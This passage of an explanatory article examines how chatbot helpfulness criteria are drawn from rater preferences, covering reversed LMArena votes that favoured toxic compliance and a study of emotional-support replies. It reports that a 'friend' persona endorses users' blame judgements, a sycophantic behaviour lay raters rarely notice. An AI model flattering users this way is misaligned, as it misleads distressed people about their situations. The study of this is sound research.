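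A single feature can also combine behaviours that a guideline should treat differently. In Anthropic's data, replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question did 14 points worse. Deflecting is unhelpful, but expressing uncertainty can be honest, and Anthropic had told its crowdworkers to value honesty. The feature doesn't show whether raters disliked evasion, honest uncertainty or both.

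Correctness is largely missing from these lists. The researchers removed questions with correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether a statement is true. Yet in HelpSteer, correctness predicted helpfulness far better than any other attribute. A designer who defined "helpful" using only the discovered features would probably leave out correctness.

A criterion that raters really use may still not belong in the definition of helpfulness. LMArena visitors often chose a reply that fulfilled a toxic request over one that refused, and these votes may well have reflected their real preferences. Movva and colleagues judged the votes unsuitable for training and reversed the recorded winner in 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46% on a safety test, up from 9%. Guessing would score 25%. The model's other scores hardly changed. The features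 made the votes easy to find, but the decision to reverse them depended on a view of how chatbots should behave.

### Qualities that users' preferences miss

If raters don't notice a quality, it may not affect their choices, and analysing those choices then won't reveal it. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) looked for such qualities in emotional support. Working with a clinical psychologist, they used theories of how people regulate each other's emotions to define nine dimensions. For each one, a judge decides whether the behaviour is present and, if so, scores it from 1 to 4.

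The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or sought advice. It replied to each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies, and 8,930 received scores from both.

Factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to rise and fall together, reduced the nine dimensions to three factors. Suppose a user writes that a friend cancelled dinner and obviously doesn't care about them:

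| Factor | What the reply does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Comforts the user | "Of course you're disappointed" |
| Reframe | Offers another way of seeing the situation | "Could she just have been worn out?" |
| Endorse | Agrees with the user's account of events or of who is to blame | "She obviously doesn't value you" |

Endorse was almost unrelated to the other two, with correlations of 0.04 and −0.10, so a reply can be equally comforting whether or not it takes the user's side. The instructions changed the mixture. The table gives the change from the replies with no special instruction, in standard deviations:

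| Instruction | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend endorsed the user more than the therapist did, mostly by agreeing with the user's interpretation and moral judgement. The friend's language was no more heated than the therapist's.

The researchers then had 94 US adults, recruited through Prolific, judge replies to 30 of the posts. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average helpfulness scores were 2.73 with no instruction, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. These raters also looked for the nine behaviours. Two clinically trained raters had scored 60 of the replies and agreed on 30 instances of endorsing behaviour. The majority of lay raters spotted 18 of these.

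Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings have a blind spot. The similar scores are good evidence that a company couldn't tell the friend from the therapist by asking which was more helpful, but they don't establish why. Raters may have missed the endorsement, noticed it and not minded, or liked it about as much as the therapist's extra reframing. The 60% detection rate is also uncertain, with an interval from 42% to 75%, and lay raters caught only 67% of reframing. The lack of agreement among individual lay raters is better evidence that endorsement is hard to see. Their reliability was 0.08 for endorsement, compared with 0.29 for soothing and 0.27 for reframing.

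The experts also found endorsement difficult to judge. Their weighted kappa was 0.80 for Soothe and 0.69 for Reframe but only 0.40 for Endorse, with a margin from 0.04 to 0.64. Each AI judge's agreement with the experts' average was 0.63 or higher on all three factors. That's encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately included many replies with high or low Endorse scores, which tends to raise kappa.

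All results for the 8,930 replies rely on the AI judges. The researchers warn that language models may share blind spots with the model that wrote the replies, and the agreement between the two judges can't rule this out.

The study measured the content of the replies, not their effects on readers, so it can't show that endorsement makes distress worse. Sometimes taking the user's side is right. A tenant whose landlord has illegally kept a deposit may need to hear that the landlord is in the wrong, but a cancelled dinner is weak evidence of whether a friend cares. Under a guideline on endorsement, raters would have to check whether the user's own account supports the conclusion the chatbot endorses.
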